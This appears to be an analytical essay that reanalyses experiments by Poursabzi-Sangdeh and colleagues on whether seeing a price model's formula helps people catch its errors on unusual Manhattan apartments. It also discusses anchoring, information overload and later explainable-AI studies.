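The last apartment was the invented one with three bathrooms, which both models priced at $1.5 million after rounding. It had no sale price, so the researchers compared how far people deviated from the model's prediction. People who saw the formula deviated less than people with a black box (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The researchers preregistered this direction for Experiment 2 and found it again (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001).

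The average estimates were as follows:

| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, two features | $1.48 million | $146,000 |
| Formula, eight features | $1.38 million | $136,000 |
| Black box, two features | $1.36 million | $132,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $1.25 million | $122,000 |
| Model's prediction | $1.5 million | about $150,000 |

The estimates from people with the two-feature formula almost exactly matched the model's, on average. Even the $1.25 million from the eight-feature black-box group looks high. The formula would price the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom, so an estimate of $1.25 million adds more than $200,000 for each of the two extra bathrooms. The group without a model gave lower estimates than the groups with one, as it had for the apartment with two bathrooms.

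The results for typical apartments suggest that the formula does not simply make people defer to a model. On those apartments, where the model was usually good, the formula groups in Experiment 1 moved slightly farther from its predictions than the black-box groups did, by an average of about $12,000 (p = 0.016). They followed the model more closely than the black-box groups only where it was badly wrong.

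### Equal deviations, unequal errors

In Experiment 1, the formula groups made clearly larger errors than the black-box groups on the one-bedroom with two bathrooms, but their absolute deviation from the model's prediction was not significantly different. The paper's statistical tables imply a difference of only about $10,000, give or take $16,000. This is puzzling because if seeing the formula made people less accurate, it should have kept them closer to the model's inflated price.

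The two models' different predictions for this apartment can't explain why the formula and black-box participants differed, because about half of each group had the two-feature model and half had the eight-feature one.

When an estimate is between the sale price and the model's prediction, each dollar below the prediction reduces the error by a dollar. If every estimate had been in that range, equal deviations from the prediction would have meant equal errors, so some people must have guessed above the prediction or below the sale price. An estimate above the prediction counts as a deviation just as one below it does, but it makes the error larger. The results would be consistent with each other if people who saw the formula raised the model's price more often, or by more, than people who did not.

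The apartment with three bathrooms gives good evidence that something like this happened. Averaging the figures in the table above, the formula groups in Experiment 1 valued it at about $1.43 million and the black-box groups at about $1.305 million, a gap of $125,000. The paper's statistical tables imply that the average absolute deviations differed by only about $37,000. Had nobody gone above $1.5 million, the two figures would be the same. Let x be how much less the formula groups took off the prediction, per person, and y how much more they added to it. Then

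x + y = $125,000

x − y = $37,000

which gives x = $81,000 and y = $44,000. So about two thirds of the gap came from smaller reductions, and the other third came from people who thought that $1.5 million was too little. The same calculation for Experiment 2 splits a gap of $14,000 into about $10,000 and $4,000. All these figures are approximate, because the published averages are rounded.

Absolute deviation therefore understates the formula's effect on people's estimates, by a factor of about three in Experiment 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the signed difference in their fourth experiment, but they don't explain the mismatch in the first.

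The training phase may have encouraged participants to value a small one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at more than $1.5 million. Only two of the ten training apartments had two bathrooms, and the model badly underpriced both. It predicted $2.4 million for one that had sold for $2.9 million, and $1.7 million for the other, which had sold for $2.0 million. Both were large family apartments, so their extra value had little to do with the number of bathrooms. But a participant trying to learn from the feedback could easily have concluded that the model's predictions are too low for apartments with more than one bathroom. That conclusion was wrong for the unusual apartments at the end of the test, which the model overpriced.

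Every participant with a model got the same feedback, so the feedback alone doesn't explain why the formula groups went higher. Perhaps seeing a separate line for bathrooms in the formula made the lesson easier to draw, but the experiments recorded nothing about people's reasoning that could confirm this guess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have put their data and code online, so it would be easy to check how many people in each group went above the prediction for the apartment with two bathrooms.

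### When having the model pays

A model that helps on typical cases and harms on unusual ones can still be worth having, depending on how common the unusual cases are. Suppose that having the model reduces a person's average error by G on a typical case and increases it by L on an unusual one. If p is the share of unusual cases, the average benefit per case is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive when G is greater than p × (G + L), or in other words when

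p < G / (G + L)

Experiment 1 supplies G. People without a model had an average error of $331,000 on typical apartments and people with one had $237,000, so G is $94,000. The paper doesn't give L in dollars, so the losses in this table are invented:

| Loss per unusual case (invented) | Highest share of unusual cases at which the model pays |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 48% |
| $200,000 | 32% |
| $400,000 | 19% |

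The experiment does give an upper bound on L, the extra error from having the model. On the one-bedroom with two bathrooms, people with a model made smaller errors than the model did, and the larger of the two models' errors was $551,000. L therefore can't be more than $551,000, even if people without a model were perfectly accurate. With L at $551,000, the break-even share would be 14.6%, so the true break-even share for apartments like this one is higher.

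It is probably much higher. The t statistic of −7.99 implies that the loss was a little over half the standard deviation of individual errors. If that standard deviation was $200,000, also an invented number, L is about $113,000 and the break-even share is 45%.

Apartments this strange seem to be rare on the Upper West Side, though nobody has counted them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues searched the sales for unusual apartments on which both models made the same large mistake and found none. Someone pricing ordinary listings there would almost certainly do better with the model than without it.

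The rule treats an error of $500,000 as five times as bad as an error of $100,000, which may suit a website that publishes estimates but not a buyer who could be ruined by one bad purchase. For such a buyer, L should count for more, which makes the acceptable share of unusual cases smaller. The share p also includes only unusual cases on which the model does about as much harm as it did here. A strange apartment that the model happens to price correctly counts with the ordinary cases.

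The same reasoning applies to the choice between copying the model and adjusting its predictions. On typical apartments, participants' adjustments increased their average error by $72,000, from the model's $165,000 to $237,000. On the one-bedroom with two bathrooms, the adjustments helped. If they reduced the error there by $150,000 (an invented figure), adjusting every prediction would beat copying every prediction only if more than 72/(72 + 150), or 32%, of apartments were of this kind. A person who could tell the two kinds of apartment apart would do better than either policy by copying the model on typical apartments and disregarding its price on the others.

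### Limits of the design

In both experiments, having a model made people's predictions worse for the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The effect was large compared with its standard error, but it is a result about one apartment. The finding that people with the formula stay closer to a bad prediction rests mainly on one other apartment, which the researchers invented. Adding participants would make the averages for these two apartments more precise, but it wouldn't show whether a different pair would give the same result.

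Both apartments are also unusual in the same way: they have too many bathrooms, and the model prices them too high. People might do better with an oddity that is easier to value, such as a missing kitchen, and worse with one that makes the model's price too low. The training apartments may also have taught participants to expect the model's price to be too low, rather than too high, for an apartment with many bathrooms.

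The participants were members of the public, many of whom had probably never priced an apartment in Manhattan. They received a flat payment, so they had no financial reason to look closely at the 22nd listing. An estate agent with money at stake might notice a third bathroom at once and know roughly what it is worth. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list lay participants, a single type of model and a single subject as limitations, and say that results might differ with experts, other tasks or other models.

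They also worry about details of the two models. The two-feature model used bathrooms and floor area but not bedrooms, which may have seemed odd, and people may have distrusted it because they could see six facts that it left out. The eight-feature formula had a negative weight for total rooms. This makes statistical sense because the number of rooms overlaps with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, but a participant could easily take it for a mistake. Either reaction would make people follow a model less closely for reasons unrelated to transparency in general.

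Asking participants to guess the model's prediction before they saw it may have affected the results. This step helps test whether people understand a model, but few people who use one at work would do it. It also gave every participant with a model an extra number to think about before the final estimate. The researchers dropped the step in their third and fourth experiments. The disadvantage of the formula disappeared in the third but came back in the fourth for people who got no warning about unusual apartments, so the guessing step can't be the whole cause.

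That fourth experiment used the same three-bathroom apartment with 800 new participants. Together with Experiment 2, it makes the result fairly secure within this design. But the same team ran all of these experiments, and as of 2026 no independent group seems to have published a replication of the first two or a reanalysis of their data.

*(De)Noise* (2024), which is about inconsistency between human decision-makers, borrowed part of the design and used 30 apartments from the same data set. It raises a problem for any attempt to repeat the experiments now. Property prices have risen since the apartments sold in the mid-2010s, so people today may guess too high, while people from cheaper parts of the country may guess too low. A new group without a model might therefore make quite different errors from the 2018 group, which would change both G and L.

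*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports a house-price experiment with a similar structure. Participants priced 24 houses in Ames, Iowa, with the help of a linear model, and learned the real prices of the twelve houses in the training phase. The model lacked some features that affect the price. In both the training phase and the test, the researchers chose houses so that the missing features would have raised the prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half. This avoids one weakness of the original, because participants couldn't succeed by always pricing above the model or always pricing below it.

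## Why people who saw the model's formula corrected it less

People who saw the model's formula entered higher prices for a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms than people who didn't see it. Before the first experiment, the researchers had expected the formula to help people catch the model's mistakes. Their reasoning seems sound, because the formula shows that the model adds $350,000 for every bathroom. People should see this, realise that it is absurd for such a small apartment, and enter a lower price, so at least one of these steps must have failed.

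The formula itself was hard to miss, because it appeared on the screen with every apartment.

Realising that this is absurd is harder, because people have to notice the odd layout and know that two extra bathrooms in such a small apartment add far less than $700,000. Few people outside New York know what a bathroom adds to a Manhattan price, and participants who saw the two-feature version read in their instructions that each bathroom is worth $350,000, as if this were a fact about the market. Some may have taken it as useful information.

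People who saw the formula did worse than people with a black box, who had the same listing and the same predicted price. Being unable to judge the formula could explain why it didn't help them, but not why they did worse.

### Overload and anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two mechanisms, information overload and anchoring, and both could be at work.

The researchers use "information overload" to mean that people shown too many numbers miss something they would otherwise notice. The term refers to visual attention, not to the difficulty of remembering figures. Someone shown a black-box model sees little besides the listing, so the three bathrooms stand out more.

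The anchoring explanation concerns participants' guesses in Experiments 1 and 2 about what the model would predict. They guessed before seeing each prediction, and the guess stayed on the screen while they entered their own price. People with the two-feature formula could calculate that the model would predict about $1.5 million. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. If people's final prices drift toward their earlier guesses, black-box users would have ended up further from the model's mistaken prediction because they had misjudged what it would be.

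The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Change to the experiment | If overload causes the harm | If anchoring on the guess causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Show eight features instead of two | The formula does more harm | The formula does less harm |
| Ask for first estimates before showing the model | The harm shrinks | The harm shrinks |
| Drop the guess | The harm remains | The harm disappears |
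| Point out the odd layout | The harm shrinks | The harm remains |

Experiments 1 and 2 already varied the number of features the model used. In Experiment 1, showing people the formula raised their average estimate for the apartment with three bathrooms by $120,000 with the two-feature model and by $130,000 with the eight-feature model. In Experiment 2, it raised the average by $14,000 with each model.

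Neither explanation fits these figures very well. Overload should do more harm when the screen shows eight weights, and anchoring should do less. The anchoring effect should be weaker because people with the eight-feature formula were no better than black-box users at guessing the model's predictions, at least on typical apartments. But each group had only about 150 to 250 people, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

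Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point to other evidence for overload, from unplanned analyses. On typical apartments, people with the eight-feature formula made the worst guesses of the model's predictions, strayed farthest from those predictions and made slightly larger errors. But the errors of the four groups with a model differed by at most $16,000 in Experiment 1, where the average apartment cost $1.2 million. Overload should also have made people with the eight-feature formula the least likely to notice anything odd about the three-bathroom apartment, but their estimates for it averaged $1.38 million, $100,000 less than those of people with the two-feature formula.

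### Experiment 3: estimating before seeing the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their third experiment mainly to measure weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the model's prediction after seeing it, as a share of the gap between that prediction and their initial estimate. They recruited 1,000 new participants, paid them $1.50 each, and returned to the original Manhattan prices. They excluded one participant who reported technical problems from the analysis.

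The training phase had only three apartments and no model. Participants then estimated the prices of all twelve test apartments in random order, still not knowing that they would see a model. After that, the researchers introduced the model, with or without its formula, and took participants through the twelve apartments again, with the two unusual ones last. For each apartment, participants saw a reminder of their first estimate, then the model's prediction, and then entered a final price. They never guessed what the model would predict.

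Seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference on the unusual apartments. The result was t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.337 for the one-bedroom with two bathrooms, and t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.847 for the one with three.

The paper's statistical tables imply that, on the three-bathroom apartment, people with the formula stayed about $3,000 closer to the model's prediction than people without it, give or take $27,000. In Experiment 1, they stayed about $37,000 closer. The difference between these two results could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). Including Experiment 2, with its prices multiplied back by ten, makes chance an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.007), so something in the new procedure probably mattered.

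Both explanations can account for the change. Participants had already studied each listing with no formula to distract them, so they were more likely to have noticed the three bathrooms. When they entered the final price, they also had a different number in front of them, their own first estimate. They had made it before any model appeared, so it couldn't depend on whether they later saw the formula. Since the experiment removed the distraction and the guess together, it can't separate overload from anchoring.

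On typical apartments, people who saw the formula did follow the model more. They gave its predictions an average weight of 0.64, whether the model had two features or eight. With a black box, the weights were 0.55 and 0.60. The overall difference is significant (F(1,818) = 10.47, p = 0.001), but the comparison the researchers had registered, between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box, is not. As the researchers had originally hoped, the formula seems to have led people in this experiment to follow the model more where it was usually good, with no sign that they followed it more where it was bad.

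A fifth group saw the eight-feature black box's predictions labeled "Human Expert". They gave these predictions a weight of 0.61, almost the same as the 0.60 given by the group that saw the label "Model". People's reliance on the model in this task therefore doesn't seem to come from special deference to machines.

### Experiment 4: the red message

The fourth experiment separated the effect of overload from the effect of anchoring on the guess. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited another 800 people, paid them $1.00 each and used only the two-feature model. Participants again trained with the model, on five apartments whose real sale prices they saw. In the test they saw each prediction, rated their confidence in it and entered their own price, without first guessing what the model would predict.

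The test had five typical apartments, then an unusual one, another typical one, and a second unusual one. Both unusual apartments were invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. One was the familiar apartment of 726 square feet, and the other had only 350 square feet. With each of these two, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed half of the participants a message in red, telling them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to consider this when making predictions.

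The average estimates were as follows:

| Group | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Formula, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |
| Model's prediction, rounded | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |

Without the message, the formula again kept people closer to the model's excessive price than a black box did, both for the larger apartment (t(393) = −3.65, p < 0.001) and for the smaller one (t(395) = −3.51, p < 0.001). With the message, the formula and black-box groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101). The message also lowered estimates overall (t(791) = −4.72 for the larger apartment and t(795) = −5.00 for the smaller one).

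Experiment 4 is strong evidence that anchoring on the guess is not the whole explanation. Nobody made a guess in that experiment, yet seeing the formula raised the average estimate for the 726-square-foot apartment by $110,000. In Experiment 1, where everyone made a guess, seeing the formula for the same two-feature model raised the average by $120,000. Guessing may have added to the effect in the earlier experiments, but most of the formula's harm evidently doesn't depend on it.

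The case for overload depends on the message that pointed out the layout. On the larger apartment, this message lowered the average estimate by $160,000 for people with the formula and by $50,000 for people with a black box. We would expect this difference if the formula had distracted people from the layout.

However, by asking people to take the layout into consideration, the message also hinted that the model had not done so and that the researchers expected a different price. Someone who had noticed the three bathrooms from the start, but trusted the model to handle them, would then have had a reason to change the estimate too. A cleaner test would compare this message with one that only states the layout, and would also show the original message with some apartments that the model prices correctly. People still had to decide for themselves whether the model's price was too high or too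 low, and on average they adjusted it in the right direction.

The difference with the message was not significant, but it also may not be zero. On the 350-square-foot apartment, people with the formula still gave estimates $50,000 higher on average, with a margin of error of about $60,000 either way. The true difference could be nothing or as large as the $110,000 found without the message.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered separate tests with and without the message. It would be better to test whether the message narrowed the gap between the formula and black-box groups, and their published figures allow a rough estimate. The gap shrank by $110,000 on the larger apartment, with a t statistic of about 2.5, so the narrowing is probably real. It shrank by $60,000 on the smaller one, with a t statistic of about 1.4, a change that chance could easily produce.

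Overload also can't explain why estimates stayed so high among people who saw the message that the layout was unusual. They still valued the 726-square-foot apartment at $1.27 million on average, about $450,000 more than the formula would predict if it had one bathroom. Noticing the unusual layout made people lower their estimates, but probably not by enough.

### The lesson from the training phase

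Another difference between the experiments, in how participants were trained, fits the results as well as overload does. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where the formula did harm, participants trained by comparing the model's predictions with real sale prices. In Experiment 3, where it did not, they never saw the two together.

The training could matter because it included two family apartments that the model priced too low, which may have taught people who saw the formula that bathrooms are worth even more than $350,000. Nobody could have learned this in Experiment 3, because nobody saw how the model's errors related to bathrooms. Experiment 4 kept one of the two apartments.

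People may also have used the formula to learn what each feature is worth, as some in the pilot study for Experiment 3 seem to have done, without learning anything about its errors. Someone who has learned from the formula that a bathroom adds $350,000 has no reason to object when the model adds that amount for each of three bathrooms. Forming a view of each apartment before seeing the formula, as people did in the final version of Experiment 3, would protect against this too.

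Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not test either possibility, but they suggest interviewing people or asking them to think aloud. Researchers could also easily repeat Experiment 4 with training apartments whose extra bathrooms the model overprices. If the formula then helped people, what they learned in training would be a better explanation than overload.

### Whether following the model is anchoring

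Seeing the formula explains only part of the error in Experiments 1 and 2, because people with a black-box model also valued the unusual apartments more highly than people with no model. The researchers suspect that the predicted price acted as an anchor. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to this use of the term in research on AI advice.

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations, so letting it affect the estimate was a mistake. A model's prediction usually does contain relevant information, and Collins argues that using it is reasonable even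 when the prediction turns out to be wrong.

His main example is *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), in which Rastogi and colleagues asked people to use a table of facts about a student to predict whether the student would pass a class. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose training cases that matched this figure. In the test, they reversed eight of the model's 36 predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. They measured anchoring by how often people agreed with the model, and hypothesised that people with more time would adjust more. People with 25 seconds per case disagreed with the reversed predictions more often than people with less time, though Collins thinks the result is barely significant.

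In a second experiment, people without a model did better than people with one on the cases the model got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring does harm. Collins replies that, to do equally well on those cases, people with a model would have had to ignore it completely, which makes no sense if they believe it is right 85% of the time. He adds that agreement with the model doesn't show whether people start from its answer and adjust too little or accept it unless they have a clear reason not to.

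A simple calculation shows how far his objection applies to the apartments. Suppose that a person's own errors and the model's errors are independent and that neither tends to be too high or too low. If their typical sizes are s₁ for the person and s₂ for the model, the best weight to put on the model is

w = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²)

In Experiment 1, the average error on typical apartments was $331,000 for people without a model and $165,000 for the model, which gives w = 0.80. The actual weights in Experiment 3 were between 0.55 and 0.64, so people moved too little toward the model. Their caution was understandable, because they had seen no record of the model's accuracy. Collins argues that too little reliance is the more common problem in statistical tasks, where models tend to outperform people.

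If a person thinks the one-bedroom with two bathrooms is worth $700,000 and sees the model's prediction of $1.2 million, the sensible estimate is $1.1 million, with a weight of 0.80 on the prediction. That estimate is wrong by about $450,000 even though the person is unbiased, because the model's record on typical apartments doesn't show that it errs on this one. If the person recognised that the model's typical error on such layouts might be $500,000 (an invented figure), the best weight would fall to 0.30 and the estimate to about $850,000.

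The objection is therefore correct that we shouldn't treat every high estimate as a sign of anchoring. A person who doesn't notice the unusual layout may be using the prediction sensibly. It is also hard to say that someone adjusted too little without knowing how reliable they thought the model was.

This is a weaker explanation of the difference between the formula and black-box groups. Both groups saw the same predictions, so only the formula gave them different reasons to trust the model, and someone who understood the formula would have trusted the model less on an apartment with three bathrooms. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Once they saw the actual prediction, their guess was out of date, and being pulled toward it would be a genuine bias. But most of the harm also appeared in Experiment 4, where participants made no guess.

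Researchers still use weight of advice as a measure of anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on experts who assess pathology images with AI assistance, reports an average weight of 0.51 and calls this moderate anchoring. That figure would also fit experts who rightly considered the AI about as reliable as themselves. The effect of time pressure is more informative, because hurrying an expert doesn't improve the advice. In a regression, time pressure raised the influence of the AI's advice from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered that of the expert's own first judgment from 0.57 to 0.50. But relying more on advice may be sensible for someone who has no time to check it.

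### Later experiments with explanations

Since 2022, researchers have tested many other ways of explaining predictions, and their results suggest that explanations help more when they make the mistake itself visible. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants solved mazes with help from an AI, some of whose solutions went through walls. People followed these wrong solutions less when the explanation showed the error more clearly, for example by highlighting the crossing in blue. The apartment formula, by contrast, showed the same $350,000 per bathroom for a sensible apartment as for an absurd one, so readers had to work out for themselves which apartments were absurd.

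People with enough knowledge can sometimes do that. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants thought aloud while estimating house prices, salaries or energy use with various explanations. One objected that the model gave too much weight to education, saying that nobody checks whether a person with 25 years of work experience has a degree. Less technical participants struggled with the linear weights.

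Other participants in the same study saw similar cases with both the AI's prediction and the true value. One noticed that the predictions for these houses were all too low and raised the estimate. Similar cases can help people work out the direction of an error, which a formula doesn't show. They work badly if they differ from the new case in a way that matters, as the family apartments in the New York training phase differed from a one-bedroom with three bathrooms. *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes another think-aloud study, by Chen and colleagues, which found anchoring when people used graphs of the features but not when they used examples.

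In the closest recent test with house prices, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026, *Improving understanding and trust in AI*) gave 236 people an AI's predicted prices with one of three kinds of explanation, or with none. Feature importance scores, which show how much each feature matters to the prediction, did not significantly improve people's estimates (p = 0.163). Neither did a single counterfactual, an example of how the features would have to change for the prediction to cross some threshold (p = 0.079). Counterfactuals that gave a range of values for each feature did improve estimates compared with no explanation, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

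People who saw the ranges also chose more often to let the AI set the price. This was a good choice in the experiment, because people tended to make larger errors when they set it themselves. Röber and colleagues did not test unusual houses, where relying more on the AI could do harm. The ranges also did not make people significantly better at predicting the AI's price for a new house, so they don't seem to have relied on the AI more because they understood better how it works.

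If the formula overloads people, it might help to hide it until they ask for it, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a related idea with 306 people who judged loan applications. They could ask about the model's reasoning in a conversation or read it from a dashboard, and the conversation improved their understanding and trust only slightly. The study doesn't settle whether hiding the formula would help people notice an odd case.

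An existing data set could help with that question. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes an experiment in which people priced houses with no explanation, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values plus highlights. SHAP values divide a prediction into a contribution from each feature. According to *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), the released data cover 437 participants and 240 houses. Someone could sort the houses by how unusual they are and check whether the SHAP values made people follow the model more on the unusual ones. However, participants gave all twelve of their own estimates before they saw any predictions, as in Experiment 3. If that order protects people from the harm of a visible formula, the harm may not show up in these data.

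## Whether people correct more when the case is more unusual

People who saw a red message about an odd layout took more off the model's price, but probably not enough. People can correct a model more as cases become more unusual and still not increase their corrections enough.

A straight line can express both. Suppose someone prices many apartments with a model's help. For each apartment, we plot the amount they took off the prediction (m − u) against the amount by which the prediction was too high (m − a):

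amount taken off = α + β × model's error

If the model's errors grow as cases become more unusual, the first claim is that β is above zero. The second claim is that β is 1 and α is zero. Suppose the model's prediction is $100,000 too high for one apartment and $500,000 too high for another, and a person lowers the predictions by $50,000 and $150,000. The second error is $400,000 larger than the first, but the correction is only $100,000 larger, so β is 0.25. This person corrects the worse prediction by three times as much but still leaves it $350,000 too high. Someone who takes the same amount off every prediction has a β of zero.

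### Four one-bedroom apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used four one-bedroom apartments that form a rough scale. The first is an ordinary apartment with one bathroom, and participants in Experiment 4 saw it between the two invented ones. The table shows how much of the model's price comes from the extra bathrooms. It also gives each apartment's Mahalanobis distance from the twenty typical apartments, this time calculated from bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area together.

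| Bathrooms and floor area | Model's price | Model's price with one bathroom | Added by extra bathrooms | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom, 788 sq ft | $878,000 | $878,000 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 2 bathrooms, 750 sq ft | $1,190,000 | $840,000 | 42% | 3.0 |
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1,516,000 | $816,000 | 86% | 6.2 |
| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1,140,000 | $440,000 | 159% | 7.5 |

Both measures put the apartments in the same order, but the sizes of the gaps between them differ. Between the last two apartments, the percentage nearly doubles while the distance grows by only a fifth. Whether people's corrections keep pace with unusualness therefore depends partly on how we measure unusualness.

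The percentages also don't show how wrong the model is. The ordinary apartment sold for $1,170,000, $292,000 more than the model's price, so the right correction was upward. The apartment with two bathrooms sold for $649,000. Taking the whole $350,000 for its second bathroom off the model's price would still leave it $191,000 too high. Ordinary errors of this size affect every apartment, and four apartments are too few for them to average out.

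### How much people took off

The cleanest comparison is between the two invented apartments in Experiment 4, because the same people priced both and saw them in random order. These are the average amounts they took off the model's rounded predictions of $1.5 million and $1.1 million:

| Group | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, no message | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Black box, no message | $180,000 | $180,000 |
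| Formula, message | $230,000 | $210,000 |
| Black box, message | $230,000 | $260,000 |

Across the four groups, people took about $178,000 off the price of the larger apartment and $180,000 off the price of the smaller, more unusual one. In dollars, they corrected the two prices by nearly the same amount.

This may not be a mistake. The extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's price for each apartment, so someone who thinks they are worthless should take $700,000 off both. That would be 46% of the model's price for the larger apartment and 61% for the smaller one. People took off about 12% and 16%. Both the ideal and the actual percentages are about a third higher for the smaller, more unusual apartment, so people did correct it more in percentage terms, and in about the right proportion. But for each apartment, they removed only about a quarter of what the bathrooms had added.

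The cut should arguably have been larger for the smaller apartment, even in dollars, because three bathrooms leave very little living space in 350 square feet, but nobody can say how much larger without a sale price.

The step from two bathrooms to three should be more informative, because it doubles the amount the extra bathrooms add, from $350,000 to $700,000. The paper's text doesn't state an average estimate for the apartment with two bathrooms, though a chart in its appendix plots the averages for Experiment 3. The paper's statistical tables give the standard deviation of people's absolute deviations from the prediction within each group. In Experiment 1, it was about $131,000 for the apartment with two bathrooms and $196,000 for the one with three. In Experiment 3, the figures were $117,000 and $192,000, and the ratio in Experiment 2 was similar.

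A deviation can't be less than zero, so a wider spread means that some people moved much farther from the model's prediction. The average deviation probably rose too. The spread grew by 50% to 64%, but some of that growth would have happened anyway because the model's price was a quarter to a third higher. The figures also include people who went above the prediction.

There is some evidence for the first claim and a good deal against the second. The data that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues released could answer the question for these apartments. Their participants also rated their confidence in most of the model's predictions, and a fall in those ratings from one apartment to the next would show that doubt grew even where the estimates barely changed.

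### Whether the formula does more harm on stranger apartments

Before Experiment 2, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also predicted that the formula would harm people's corrections more when the apartment was more unusual. In the experiment, the difference was significant for the apartment with three bathrooms (p < 0.001) but not for the one with two (p = 0.069). They suggest that two bathrooms may not be unusual enough for the effect to appear.

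A significant result for one apartment and a non-significant result for another do not establish a trend, because the effect could be the same size for both. For example, the formula might keep people $20,000 closer to the model's price on each apartment. With standard errors of $12,000 for the first and $8,000 for the second, the t statistics would be 1.7 and 2.5, so only the second result would be significant.

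The paper's tables imply that in Experiment 2, where prices were divided by ten, the formula kept people about $1,850 closer to the prediction on the two-bathroom apartment and about $6,700 closer on the three-bathroom one. The difference between these effects is about $4,800. Its standard error is about $1,900 if a person's deviations on the two apartments are unrelated, and smaller if people who stray far on one tend to stray far on the other, so the t statistic is at least 2.5. The same calculation gives at least 1.8 for Experiment 1, where the two effects were about $10,000 and $37,000.

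The two experiments combined give a t statistic of about 3, so the formula's effect on deviations was probably larger for the apartment with three bathrooms. The prediction seems to have been right about this pair, though the two p-values alone weren't enough to establish this. The accuracy results are less clear, because the formula had already made people less accurate on the apartment with two bathrooms.

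The effect in dollars did not grow at the next step. In Experiment 4, among people who saw no message, the formula raised the average estimate by $110,000 for both the 726-square-foot apartment and the 350-square-foot one. The samples were too small to rule out a moderate change. If people's answers for the two apartments are unrelated, the true effects could differ by about $85,000 in either direction. As a share of the model's price, the effect rose from 7% to 10%.

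Even a clear difference in how much people correct the model on two apartments can have causes other than unusualness. Participants saw that the two-bathroom apartment had been on the market for 225 days and the invented three-bathroom one for 17. A long time on the market can be a sign that an apartment is worth less than it seems. In the first two experiments, participants also saw the three-bathroom apartment last, right after another unusual one.

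A better test would ask each person to price many apartments at several levels of unusualness, in random order, with the levels matched on predicted price and on other details of the listing. Half of the participants would see the formula. The researchers could then fit

amount taken off = α + β × unusualness + γ × formula + δ × unusualness × formula

where "formula" is 1 for people who see it and 0 for everyone else. With a black box, people correct more on stranger cases if β is positive. If the formula does more harm on stranger cases, δ is negative.

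The analysis would have to allow for differences between apartments as well as between people. Even if a thousand people price the same two apartments, the study has only two levels of unusualness, and anything peculiar to one of those apartments will look like part of the trend. Testing whether people correct by enough would also require the right prices, from real sales or a simulated market.

### Adjustments that are too similar

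Research outside the housing experiments has addressed the second claim more directly. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, accepted by *Manufacturing & Service Operations Management* by July 2025, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues study predictions that people make with help from an AI. In what they call a bias adjustment framework, a model may be systematically too high or too low on some kinds of case, and the person's task is to adjust for this. The best adjustment is larger for unusual cases ("outliers") than for typical ones ("inliers"). They hypothesize that people adjust too similarly for both, which they call naïve adjusting behavior.

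A simple formula can represent the idea. The formula and the numbers that follow are illustrations and do not come from the paper. Suppose that people blend the right adjustment for the case in front of them with the average of the right adjustments for all the cases they see:

adjustment = (1 − k) × right adjustment for this case + k × average right adjustment

A person with k = 0 treats each case correctly, while a person with k = 1 makes the same adjustment every time, like the blanket discounter.

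Now suppose that the model's prices are $20,000 too high on typical apartments and $300,000 too high on unusual ones, and that k is 0.5. The results depend on how many of the apartments are unusual:

| Share of unusual apartments | Taken off typical ones (right amount: $20,000) | Taken off unusual ones (right amount: $300,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $90,000 | $230,000 |
| 10% | $34,000 | $174,000 |

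In both rows, the person takes $140,000 more off an unusual apartment than off a typical one, when the right difference is $280,000. The first claim is true of this person and the second is false. When half of the apartments are unusual, the estimates for both kinds are $70,000 away from the best ones. When only a tenth are unusual, the estimates are almost right for typical apartments but $126,000 too high for unusual ones. If people blend in this way, they will make their worst corrections where unusual cases are rare. This will be hard to see in their average performance, because most of their cases are typical.

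In the first of their online experiments, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues compared people who saw a mix of typical and unusual cases with people who saw only one kind. Those who saw the mix did not vary their adjustments enough between typical and unusual cases. Their absolute deviation from the optimal prediction was 143% to 176% greater than that of people who saw only typical or only unusual cases.

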